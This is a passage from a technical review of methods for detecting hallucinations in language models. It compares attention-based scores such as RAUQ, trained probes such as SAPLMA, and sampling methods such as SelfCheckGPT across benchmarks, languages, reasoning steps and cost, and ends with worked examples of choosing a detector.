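Vazhentsev and colleagues tested two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B, on questions, summaries and translation. The mean PRR was 0.379 for RAUQ, 0.365 for mean token entropy and 0.334 for perplexity. Switching from perplexity to mean token entropy therefore gives about two thirds of RAUQ's improvement. The remaining 0.014 can't be credited entirely to attention, because RAUQ also takes logarithms before averaging. On translation by GPT-OSS, mean token entropy did slightly better than RAUQ (0.532 against 0.525). Mean token entropy is a good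 first choice for monitoring an instruction-tuned model, since it doesn't need attention weights.

Attention matters more in base models, but the evidence there doesn't separate the benefit of attention from the benefit of letting confidence from earlier tokens fade. With Llama-3.1 8B, removing the attention weight from the formula lowered the mean PRR over 12 datasets from 0.413 to 0.330. Removing it amounts to setting $a_i$ to 1, so confidence from earlier tokens hardly fades and the first tokens dominate the score. Replacing the weight with a constant such as 0.7 would be a fairer comparison, because confidence would still fade without attention.

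### A few heads or many

Vazhentsev and colleagues conclude that only a small subset of heads is sensitive to hallucination, and RAUQ uses 13 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1 8B. Van Dijk measures how far each head's attention is from uniform. When he dropped the 50 most influential heads, the AUROC on TriviaQA rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Van Dijk removed the heads' measurements from the classifier's input but left the language model intact, so the classifier could still use more than 600 other heads. The two methods also measure different things. One measures a drop in attention to the preceding token, which is visible only in the few heads that normally attend to that token. The other measures how concentrated a head's attention is, which applies to every head, so many heads can carry overlapping information.

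There is only weak evidence about which attention heads are most useful for detecting errors. RAUQ selects heads that attend strongly to the preceding token, without using any information about errors. When Vazhentsev and colleagues compared a translation dataset with the conversational questions of CoQA, the most frequently selected head was the same in 11 of the 13 layers. This shows that mostly the same heads attend strongly to the preceding token in both tasks, but not whether they are the best heads for detecting errors.

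Van Dijk found the opposite pattern, with no head selected on all four question sets. The penalty in that classifier tends to keep one of several correlated heads and discard the rest, and a small change in the data can alter which one it keeps. The useful heads may therefore vary less between question sets than the selected heads do.

Hajji and colleagues tried averaging over all heads in a layer instead of picking one. This raised RAUQ's AUROC by 0.004 to 0.007 on five of six models and lowered it by 0.006 on the sixth. Careful head selection therefore seems to matter little in their version of RAUQ, perhaps because attention itself contributes little to it.

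### Concentrated or diffuse attention

Van Dijk expected a model that lacks knowledge to spread its attention almost evenly, whereas SinkProbe links hallucination to attention collecting on a few tokens. Van Dijk's measurements are closer to SinkProbe's account, because attention was more concentrated in wrong answers and the gap grew from the 90th to the 99th percentile. The paper also attributes its signal to "consistent attention diffusion", which doesn't fit this result. The idea that diffuse attention signals missing knowledge is plausible but has little direct support.

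RAUQ's warning sign, low attention to the preceding token, can occur with either pattern, depending on where the weight goes instead. Suppose a head divides its attention among four tokens, where the first is a start marker and the last is the preceding token.

| Attention shares | To the preceding token | Divergence from uniform | To the start marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
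| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

RAUQ's attention value drops if the head moves from the first row to either the second or the third. In the move to the second row, the start marker also becomes a stronger sink, and the divergence doesn't change. In the move to the third row, the divergence falls to zero. None of these studies measured all three quantities on the same answers, so it is unclear which shift is more common.

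The direction also varies between heads, as it did in Lookback Lens. Binkowski and colleagues argue that sinks among the answer's tokens are closely associated with hallucination, whereas sinks in the prompt don't consistently mean a lower risk. SinkProbe's classifier doesn't receive the tokens' positions, so its success doesn't test this argument.

*Seeing Clearly by Layer Two* (2024) concludes that, in models that process images, keeping attention sinks dense in the shallow layers reduces hallucination. SinkProbe's account would suggest the opposite, but the inputs and layers differ. Differences in heads, tokens and tasks can therefore explain much of the disagreement between studies, but that explanation leaves no general rule for how attention relates to hallucination.

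### Which errors attention to the input catches

In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji and colleagues test whether the best detector depends on the type of error. They call a hallucination extrinsic if it reflects a gap in what the model learnt in training, and intrinsic if it contradicts or goes beyond the supplied text.

The tests for extrinsic errors used questions from Wikipedia and prompts about things that don't exist, where the right response is to admit ignorance. The tests for intrinsic errors used SQuAD questions whose passages don't contain the answer, passages that contradict real-world facts, and passages that contradict themselves. Six instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon, Gemma and Qwen families answered the prompts. An automatic measure compared most answers with reference answers, and people labelled the answers about non-existent things.

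Semantic entropy was the best detector of extrinsic errors. Sampling methods did poorly on intrinsic errors, presumably because a misleading passage leads the model to the same answer in every sample. The best detectors of intrinsic errors were versions of RAUQ that replace attention to the preceding token with average attention to the input or to all earlier tokens. The next table shows the AUROCs for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the self-contradictory passages.

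| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.469 |
| Perplexity | 0.504 |
| RAUQ, preceding token | 0.709 |
| RAUQ, all input tokens | 0.722 |
| RAUQ, all earlier tokens | 0.722 |

Attention to the input added only 0.013 to the original RAUQ, and the arithmetic makes it doubtful that attention caused even the larger gain over perplexity. A head's weights sum to one, so the average weight on $m$ input tokens can't exceed $1/m$. For a passage of 200 tokens, that is 0.005. With $a_i$ this close to zero, the confidence in every token after the first is roughly $\alpha p_i$. If the first token keeps its plain probability, as in the original RAUQ, the score of an answer with $N$ tokens becomes

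$$u \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The first part is the perplexity score, and the second depends only on the length of the answer. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the second part is 0 for a one-token answer and 0.62 for a ten-token answer. Perplexity was no better than chance on these passages, so the rise to 0.722 may come largely from length, for example if the model's wrong answers were longer than its right ones. A token-count baseline would show whether it does, but Hajji and colleagues don't report one. They observed that the attention values were generally low, which they say is why the last two rows are nearly identical.

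Lookback Lens avoids this particular problem. It divides one average by the sum of two, so small averages can still produce a large ratio.

Two other choices favour the RAUQ versions. Hajji and colleagues picked $\alpha$ to maximise AUROC on the same benchmarks they reported. They also pooled all the question sets into one overall AUROC, which rewards a detector for recognising which set a question comes from. Mistral-7B's scores were high for questions about non-existent things, low for answerable SQuAD questions and in between for unanswerable ones. Hajji and colleagues acknowledge that the scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions less clearly within SQuAD.

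Even with these advantages, every listed RAUQ version had a lower overall PRR than semantic entropy on Mistral-Nemo and Gemma. The finding that sampling misses intrinsic errors is safer because it doesn't depend on how RAUQ works. The claim that attention to the input catches these errors needs a test in which answer length can't help detection.

### Evidence from changing attention

The results so far are correlations between attention and errors. Unusual attention might cause an error, or the model might write an unlikely name that changes the attention that follows. A hard question might also cause both the unusual attention and the error. A detector can use the correlation in any of these cases, but only the first implies that correcting the attention would correct the answer.

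In *ART*, Luo, Quan and colleagues (2026) change attention directly with their Attention Replacement Technique, which they apply only to the first two layers, where many heads spread their attention almost evenly. They score each head by comparing every attention weight $A$ with the weight $U$ that uniform attention would give, taking the larger of $A/U$ and $U/A$, and averaging the results. A perfectly uniform head scores 1. They then replace the attention weights of the lowest-scoring 10% of heads in each layer (three heads out of 32, for example) with those of the highest-scoring head or the average of several high-scoring heads.

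Luo and colleagues call the high-scoring heads "local", meaning that they attend to neighbouring tokens, but the score measures only how far a head's attention is from uniform. A head that attends mostly to a sink can therefore be mislabelled as local. For example, the four-token head used earlier to explain sink scores puts most of its weight on the first token and scores 2.16. Luo and colleagues expect such cases to be rare because they place most sinks in deeper layers, but *Seeing Clearly by Layer Two* places most of them in the first two layers of image models.

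In a preliminary test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, masking even one local head clearly lowered accuracy, while masking a few uniform heads had little effect and sometimes helped. In the main tests, on seven models, replacing uniform attention mostly raised accuracy by 0.6% to 1.7%, and by more than 3% in a few cases. The questions covered common misconceptions, logic and school mathematics.

These gains are small: if they are percentage points, they amount to 6 to 17 more correct answers per 1,000 questions. If the replacement changed whether 100 answers were right, chance alone would typically produce a net difference of about ten in either direction. The support therefore comes from the pattern across models, not from any single comparison.

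The experiment shows that attention in the first two layers affects accuracy, but it doesn't show that a detector could have recognised the wrong answers from their attention, because it doesn't compare attention in right and wrong answers. RAUQ uses attention from the middle layers, which the intervention leaves alone. A logic or arithmetic mistake also isn't necessarily a hallucination in the sense of an invented fact.

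*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports that changing attention in deeper layers of LLaVA-7B, a model that reads images, reduced hallucinations much more than changing it in shallow layers. The share of image descriptions that mentioned objects not in the picture was 55.4% under what appears to be ordinary decoding, 53.2% after a change to attention in layers 0 to 5, and 16.8% after the same change in layers 5 to 32. This doesn't contradict Luo and colleagues, who made a different change to models that read only text, but it shows that shallow layers aren't always the best place to intervene.

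A model may also hallucinate less because it writes less. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) hypothesizes that suppressing heads across all layers reduces hallucination but shortens the output. Output length has less effect on multiple-choice accuracy, which Luo and colleagues used for two of their three question sets.

### Reading attention in working systems

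Many attention results come from research code that returns every attention weight. For instance, Van Dijk switched on an option that makes the model output its attention matrices. But production systems usually run fast attention code, which doesn't store these weights.

A detector that needs only a few weights can recompute them. If the fast attention code also returns the denominator of the attention formula, the dot product of one query and one key vector is enough to recover the weight on one token. This suits RAUQ best, because it uses only the weight on the preceding token. Lookback Lens needs only the weights on the answer's tokens, because the remaining weight must belong to the context. Attention divergence and sink scores depend on every weight, so they lose more of the fast code's speed.

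For hosted models that don't return attention weights, Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the text through an open model and using its attention instead. They reason that an open model might detect ambiguous or underspecified questions. It is less likely to reveal gaps in the hosted model's knowledge, and if both models have learned the same false claim, the open model's attention may look normal too.

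Differences in architecture can cause problems even when the weights are available. Vazhentsev and colleagues had to convert the attention outputs of different models into a common format. Some layers in Gemma-2 and GPT-OSS attend only to a window of recent tokens. If the document lies outside the window, heads in those layers give it no weight, whether or not the answer is faithful. GPT-OSS also adds a learnt term to the denominator of the attention formula, so its weights on actual tokens sum to less than one. RAUQ can still use the weight on the preceding token, but the divergence and the lookback ratio would need new definitions.

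Models that replace attention with another mechanism have no attention weights. Vazhentsev and colleagues argue that RAUQ could use layer integrated gradients in these models, since the gradients worked almost as well as attention in their test. But they tested Llama-3.1 8B, an ordinary transformer, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work without attention. Integrated gradients also require repeated backward passes through the model, so RAUQ would lose its speed advantage.

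## The detectors compared on the same answers, and how to choose one

Most comparisons so far come from teams that tested their own method on models and questions they chose. Li and colleagues built OpenHalDet to run 16 detectors on the same answers. It covers 17 datasets, from trivia and summaries to code and tool use, and four main models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote one answer per prompt for the detectors to check, plus five samples at temperature 1 for the methods that need them. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers.

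The table gives AUROC for five of the detectors. "Questions" is the average over eight question sets. In self-evaluation, the model reads the question and its own answer and judges whether the answer is correct.

| Detector | Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions, Qwen3-8B | Answers from retrieved documents, Llama-3.1-8B | Tool use, Llama-3.1-8B | Summaries, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
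| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.809 | 0.780 | 0.932 | 0.666 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.666 | 0.708 | 0.832 | 0.644 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.713 | 0.665 | 0.644 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.730 | 0.629 | 0.636 |
| SAR, sentence level | 0.657 | 0.609 | 0.673 | 0.683 | 0.531 |

SAPLMA comes first in every column, and its average over all 17 datasets also beat perplexity's on each of the four main models, by 0.05 to 0.11. SelfCheckGPT did worse than perplexity on questions, although it needs five extra answers and perplexity needs none. The task affected the results as much as the method did. SAPLMA nearly always detected wrong tool calls, but on summaries it was only 0.02 ahead of perplexity and SelfCheckGPT, a gap that could easily be due to chance with about 200 test summaries.

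The probe, SAPLMA, had a larger advantage on one question set than on another. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA, SelfCheckGPT and perplexity all scored between 0.91 and 0.92. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, SAPLMA scored 0.77, SelfCheckGPT 0.67 and perplexity 0.62. This gap would be expected if the model repeats misconceptions confidently. But SAPLMA was also trained on other TruthfulQA questions, so it may have learnt which kinds of trick question the model tends to get wrong.

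Li and colleagues ran a smaller test on Llama-3.3-70B with seven datasets. SAPLMA averaged 0.757, perplexity 0.718 and SelfCheckGPT's NLI version 0.645. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, perplexity beat SAPLMA by 0.81 to 0.68. MIND, another trained classifier, averaged 0.796. It joins the last token's hidden state to the average hidden state over the whole answer, so anyone already training a probe could try both inputs.

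Access to a model's internals doesn't help by itself. On Llama-3.2-3B, white-box methods averaged 0.659, black-box methods 0.661 and grey-box methods 0.665. White-box scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.755, and the two best white-box detectors, MIND and SAPLMA, both learnt from labelled answers.

### How firm the ranking is

OpenHalDet trained and tested its probes on answers to the same dataset, which is the best case for them. In the RAUQ team's tests, SAPLMA lost nearly all of its value when it was trained on nine other tasks. OpenHalDet's results therefore show how well a probe can work with labels from the task at hand, but they don't carry over to a probe trained on other tasks.

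By contrast, the comparison put SelfCheckGPT at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues included the BERTScore and NLI versions but not the prompt version, which beat the NLI version on both the GPT-3 biographies and FavaMultiSamples. OpenHalDet also uses five samples instead of 20, and its NLI version takes the highest sentence contradiction score instead of the average. A good implementation of the prompt version might well beat perplexity on these questions.

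Li and colleagues' version of SAPLMA also differs from the original. It reads the last available layer by default, and its network has two intermediate layers instead of three. Their general default is to average hidden states over the answer. Azaria and Mitchell read the last token, and on written statements they got their best results from earlier layers. These differences may explain why SAPLMA matched MIND in OpenHalDet but fell well behind it in the RAUQ team's comparison, even with training data from the same task.

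The benchmark does not include RAUQ or Lookback Lens. ICR Probe is the only detector in it that uses attention maps, and it averaged between 0.59 and 0.61 on the four models. But ICR Probe combines attention with changes in hidden states, so its weak results are little evidence of how well RAUQ or Lookback Lens would do.

The scores need some caution because Li and colleagues describe fixing the direction of each score on the full test set, whereas a user has to choose it in advance. A detector that ranks answers backwards therefore apparently gets credit for ranking them correctly. This would explain why none of the AUROCs for single datasets is below 0.50, even though some test sets are so small that a useless detector should often fall below it by chance. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with 33 test answers, random scores would average about 0.59 under this rule. The effect is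 negligible on TriviaQA, which has nearly 2,000 test answers.

Some averages also depend on very few false answers. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, every reported AUROC is a multiple of 1/128, as would happen with 64 pairs of a false and a true answer (for instance, from eight of each) if ties count as half. SAPLMA scored 0.953 on this set and perplexity 0.531. Without this set, SAPLMA's lead over perplexity on questions shrinks from 0.14 to 0.10. Another detector, HaloScope, has results that are identical to two decimals for two different Llama models on nine datasets, which suggests a copying error.

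SAPLMA's lead over perplexity holds despite these problems, because it appears on all four models and on the larger test sets. The order of the detectors below SAPLMA is much less certain.

### All three kinds of signal, in five languages

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested all three kinds of signal on the same answers. They trained one classifier on a model's activations and another on its self-attention values, and compared both with semantic entropy and the n-gram version of SelfCheckGPT. Four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu about capitals, countries and official languages. They also answered exam questions in the same languages except Urdu.

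Both classifiers outperformed both sampling methods in every language. Again, the classifiers were trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question, and the comparison used one of SelfCheckGPT's weaker versions. According to the description of that version, a higher score means more consistent samples, but under its formula it means less consistent ones. The ranking supports training a classifier when labels exist, but it doesn't show how the best sampling method would have performed.

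The main finding is about languages with little training data. The table shows the activation-reading classifier's averages over the four models. The Bengali figures are calculated from the percentage changes that Datta and colleagues report.

| Questions | Correct answers, English | Correct answers, Bengali | AUROC, English | AUROC, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | 28% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
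| Countries | 78% | 28% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Humanities exams | 66% | 42% | 0.79 | 0.62 |

On capitals and countries, the models got far more answers wrong in Bengali than in English, but the classifier recognised wrong answers almost as well. Datta and colleagues conclude more generally that detectors' performance drops less than the models' does. The exam questions don't support this if performance is measured from chance, because the detector and the models lost about the same share. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.29 above chance to 0.12 above it, a loss of about 60%. The models' accuracy fell from 41 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options to 17 points above it, a loss of about 58%.

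A classifier trained only on English answers transferred badly. The next table gives approximate AUROCs on capitals for the attention classifier, again averaged over the four models.

| Training answers | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| English only | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| All five languages | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

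One classifier can therefore serve several languages if its training data include labelled answers in each. Detectors that need no training should also be checked in each language. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's average next-token entropy was 0.33 on English questions about capitals and 1.76 on Urdu ones, so an entropy threshold that suits English would probably flag most of the Urdu answers, including correct ones.

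### Errors inside long reasoning

A single score for the final answer doesn't show where a long chain of reasoning went wrong. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* treats each sentence as a step and trains probes to recognise steps that introduce incorrect or unsupported content. The data contain more than 200,000 steps from three models. Claude 4.5 labelled them, and people reviewed a sample.

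The table gives AUROC for single steps. One baseline averages the hidden states of all tokens written so far. The paper's own probe takes a weighted average over only the current sentence, giving the sentence's last token about 2.7 times the weight of its first.

| Probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues' truth-direction classifier | 0.604 | 0.575 | 0.683 |
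| SAPLMA | 0.828 | 0.820 | 0.909 |
| Average over all tokens so far | 0.823 | 0.810 | 0.904 |
| The paper's own probe | 0.878 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

Bürger and colleagues' classifier worked well on negated statements but much less well on reasoning steps, so good results on short written statements are poor evidence that a detector will work on reasoning steps. The paper's own probe scored 0.03 to 0.06 higher than averaging over all tokens so far, which suggests that hidden states from earlier sentences dilute the evidence about the current one.

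The accuracy claimed in the introduction is over 87%, but the accuracy on single steps was 80%, 79% and 93% for the three models. Even the 93% is less impressive than it looks, because only 14% of the DeepSeek model's steps contained an error, so accepting every step would have been 86% accurate.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third of the reasoning to 0.82 in the last third. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, it caught only about a third of the errors in the first part and more than 80% in the last. Errors are rarer early on and the evidence for them is weaker, so faulty steps seldom score as high as 0.5, even when they score higher than correct ones. A lower threshold for the early steps would help to stop a faulty chain early.

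The comparison of steps covers only probes, so it doesn't show how well sampling or attention-based methods would work. Sampling would take more computation. The three models wrote between 18 and 32 steps per question on average, so drawing five samples would mean generating roughly 90 to 160 extra sentences for each answer.

### What each detector costs

Li and colleagues timed the detectors on Llama-3.2-3B, using up to 100 answers from each of four datasets.

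| Detector | Seconds per 100 answers | Extra texts generated per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | 0 |
| Self-evaluation | 174 | 1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 441 | 5 |
| Semantic entropy | 444 | 5 |

SelfCheckGPT spends nearly all of its 441 seconds generating samples, and the NLI comparisons take only about 5 seconds. A smaller comparison model would save very little time, while halving the number of samples would nearly halve the total. Li and colleagues list only 5.1 seconds for SAR, but SAR uses the same five samples as the other sampling methods, so its full running time must be over 400 seconds.

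Vazhentsev and colleagues found a similar pattern on Llama-3.1 8B. A method that compares samples by word overlap added 425% to the time per answer, even though the comparison itself takes almost no computation. Semantic entropy added 450% and SAR 820%, compared with 0.3% for RAUQ. Drawing the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

These timings leave out labelling, which is most of the work of using a probe. The timing runs also show the effect of having too few labels. With at most 100 answers per dataset, SAPLMA had about 60 for training, and its average AUROC was 0.583, compared with 0.725 on the same four datasets in the full benchmark. Random scores would average about 0.60 with about 20 test answers per dataset and the direction of each score fixed afterwards, so the probe evidently learned very little from 60 labels.

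Whether labelling pays off depends on how many answers the detector will check. If training takes $n$ labels at a cost of $c_{\text{label}}$ each, and sampling adds $c_{\text{sampling}}$ to the cost of every answer, the probe becomes cheaper after

$$N = \frac{n\, c_{\text{label}}}{c_{\text{sampling}}}$$

answers. Suppose a probe needs 2,000 labels and sampling costs as much as generating 4.5 more answers. If an LLM judge labels an answer for the cost of generating one, the probe is cheaper after about 440 answers. If people do the labelling and each label costs as much as 100 generated answers, it takes about 44,000. A new model requires new labels, so the count starts again with every change of model. (A sampling method also needs a few hundred labelled answers for its threshold and final test, but it needs none for training.)

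### What a hosted model returns

The provider of a hosted model decides which signals a detector can use. These signals can differ between models from the same provider and change with a new version, so it helps to test the exact model before choosing a method. Test requests can show whether the reply includes a probability for every token of the answer, whether the temperature setting has any effect, and whether ten identical requests return different answers. If temperature has no effect and the answers are identical, the user can still vary the samples by rephrasing the question.

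Models that reason before answering raise two further problems. First, repeated sampling takes much more compute. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 50-token answer, ten samples take about 20,500 tokens. Second, the token probabilities of the answer depend on the reasoning before it. If the reasoning ends with "so the year is 1996", the model will give 1996 a probability near 1, even if another run would have ended with 1998. Perplexity computed over the answer alone can miss this uncertainty, but sampling can reveal it if each sample includes new reasoning.

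### Combining detectors

Combining two detectors helps only if they miss different errors. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 100 of them false, and a detector that catches 80% of the false answers and flags 20% of the true ones. It shows what a second detector with the same error rates would add if its mistakes were independent of the first one's.

| Rule | False answers caught | Mistaken alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
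|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Alarm if either detector flags the answer | 96 | 324 | 23% |
| Alarm if both flag it | 64 | 36 | 64% |

Real detectors are rarely independent. For example, perplexity, sampling and RAUQ all tend to miss errors that the model makes confidently. If the second detector catches only 5 of the 20 errors that the first one misses, the either-or rule catches 85 false answers, but mistaken alarms could still rise to 324.

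The measured gains from combining signals are modest. RAUQ, which combines attention with token probability, scored 0.027 higher in PRR than perplexity. Tan and colleagues combined probes on two models, which raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 on errors that the first model repeats in every sample. Adding a second model makes sense because its errors partly differ from the first one's.

A simple way to combine two scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ is a logistic regression on labelled validation answers:

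$$p = \sigma(b + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2)$$

This has only three parameters, so a few hundred labels are usually enough. If the combination doesn't clearly beat the better of the two scores on the test answers, it isn't worth the extra work.

Detectors can also run in sequence to save computation. If we score every answer by perplexity and run semantic entropy only on the most uncertain 30%, the average extra time falls from 450% to about 135%. However, confident errors never reach the second detector.

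### Choosing a detector

Access to the model determines which detectors can be used. The choice among them depends mainly on whether labels exist for the task and whether the task will stay the same.

| Situation | First detector to try | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Output text only | SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | Errors that every sample repeats |
| Token probabilities as well | Perplexity, with sampling if it does better on the test answers | Confident errors |
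| Full access, few labels or a changing task | RAUQ for a base model, mean token entropy for an instruction-tuned one | Confident errors |
| Full access, 1,000 or more labels, a stable task | A linear probe, plus Lookback Lens if the model answers from a document | Any change of task, model or language |

If the budget per answer rules out repeated sampling and the provider returns only text, self-evaluation is an alternative that needs one extra call. On questions, it beat SelfCheckGPT's NLI version with Qwen3-8B but lost to it narrowly with Llama-3.1-8B, so it needs testing on the model in use.

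Finally, the choice depends on which error would do the most harm, because a detector with a good average score can still fail on that error. If popular misconceptions would do the most harm, the test set should contain many of them. If the most harmful error is an invented name in a long text, the detector should score names or sentences instead of whole answers.

Suppose a company uses a hosted model to answer general questions from customers, and the provider returns only text. The company can't use probes or attention methods, so it has to rely on sampling or self-evaluation. It collects 1,000 real questions with the model's answers, has an LLM judge label the answers against reference answers, and has people check a few hundred of the labels. If 10% of the answers are false, the company has about 100 errors, half for setting the threshold and half for the final test.

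It then draws ten samples per question and compares SelfCheckGPT's prompt version with self-evaluation and answer length. It can also compute the results with only five of those samples, and use five if the other five add little. For open requests such as "Tell me about this city", the checker should count only contradictions.

The company should also read the false answers on which all the samples agree. If these are mostly harmless, SelfCheckGPT is a reasonable choice. If they include errors that could hurt customers, more samples won't help, and the company would do better to spend the money on checking claims against a reliable source or, where no source exists, on asking a model from another developer.

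An insurer might run an open-weight, instruction-tuned model on its own machines to summarise claim reports. It could use any of the detectors, but the report is the best evidence for checking the summary. A second model can compare each sentence of the summary with the report, and this comparison should be the baseline that any internal detector has to match. An internal detector is useful if the comparison is too slow, or as a further check. Sampling is a poor choice because Hajji and colleagues found that it generally fails to detect when an answer is unfaithful to a supplied text.

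The insurer can begin with mean token entropy, which needs no training, while people and an LLM judge label 1,000 to 2,000 passages. It can then train a linear probe and Lookback Lens on those passages. In Chuang and colleagues' test on eight-token windows, a classifier using hidden states did better than Lookback Lens on the task it was trained on but worse on a new one. The probe will therefore probably do better as long as the insurer's reports stay similar. It is also easier to run because it doesn't need attention weights.

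To find out how much a change would matter, the insurer should leave one kind of report, such as medical claims, out of the training data and test the probe on it. If the probe's AUROC drops close to that of token entropy, the insurer should use the probe only on the kinds of report it was trained on.

A wrong sum of money is probably the most expensive error here, and a score for the whole summary can easily miss it. SAPLMA's 0.67 on summaries in OpenHalDet came from scoring whole summaries. The insurer should score each sentence separately, send the highest-scoring ones to a person along with the matching passage of the report, and label a few hundred new passages whenever the model or the prompt changes.
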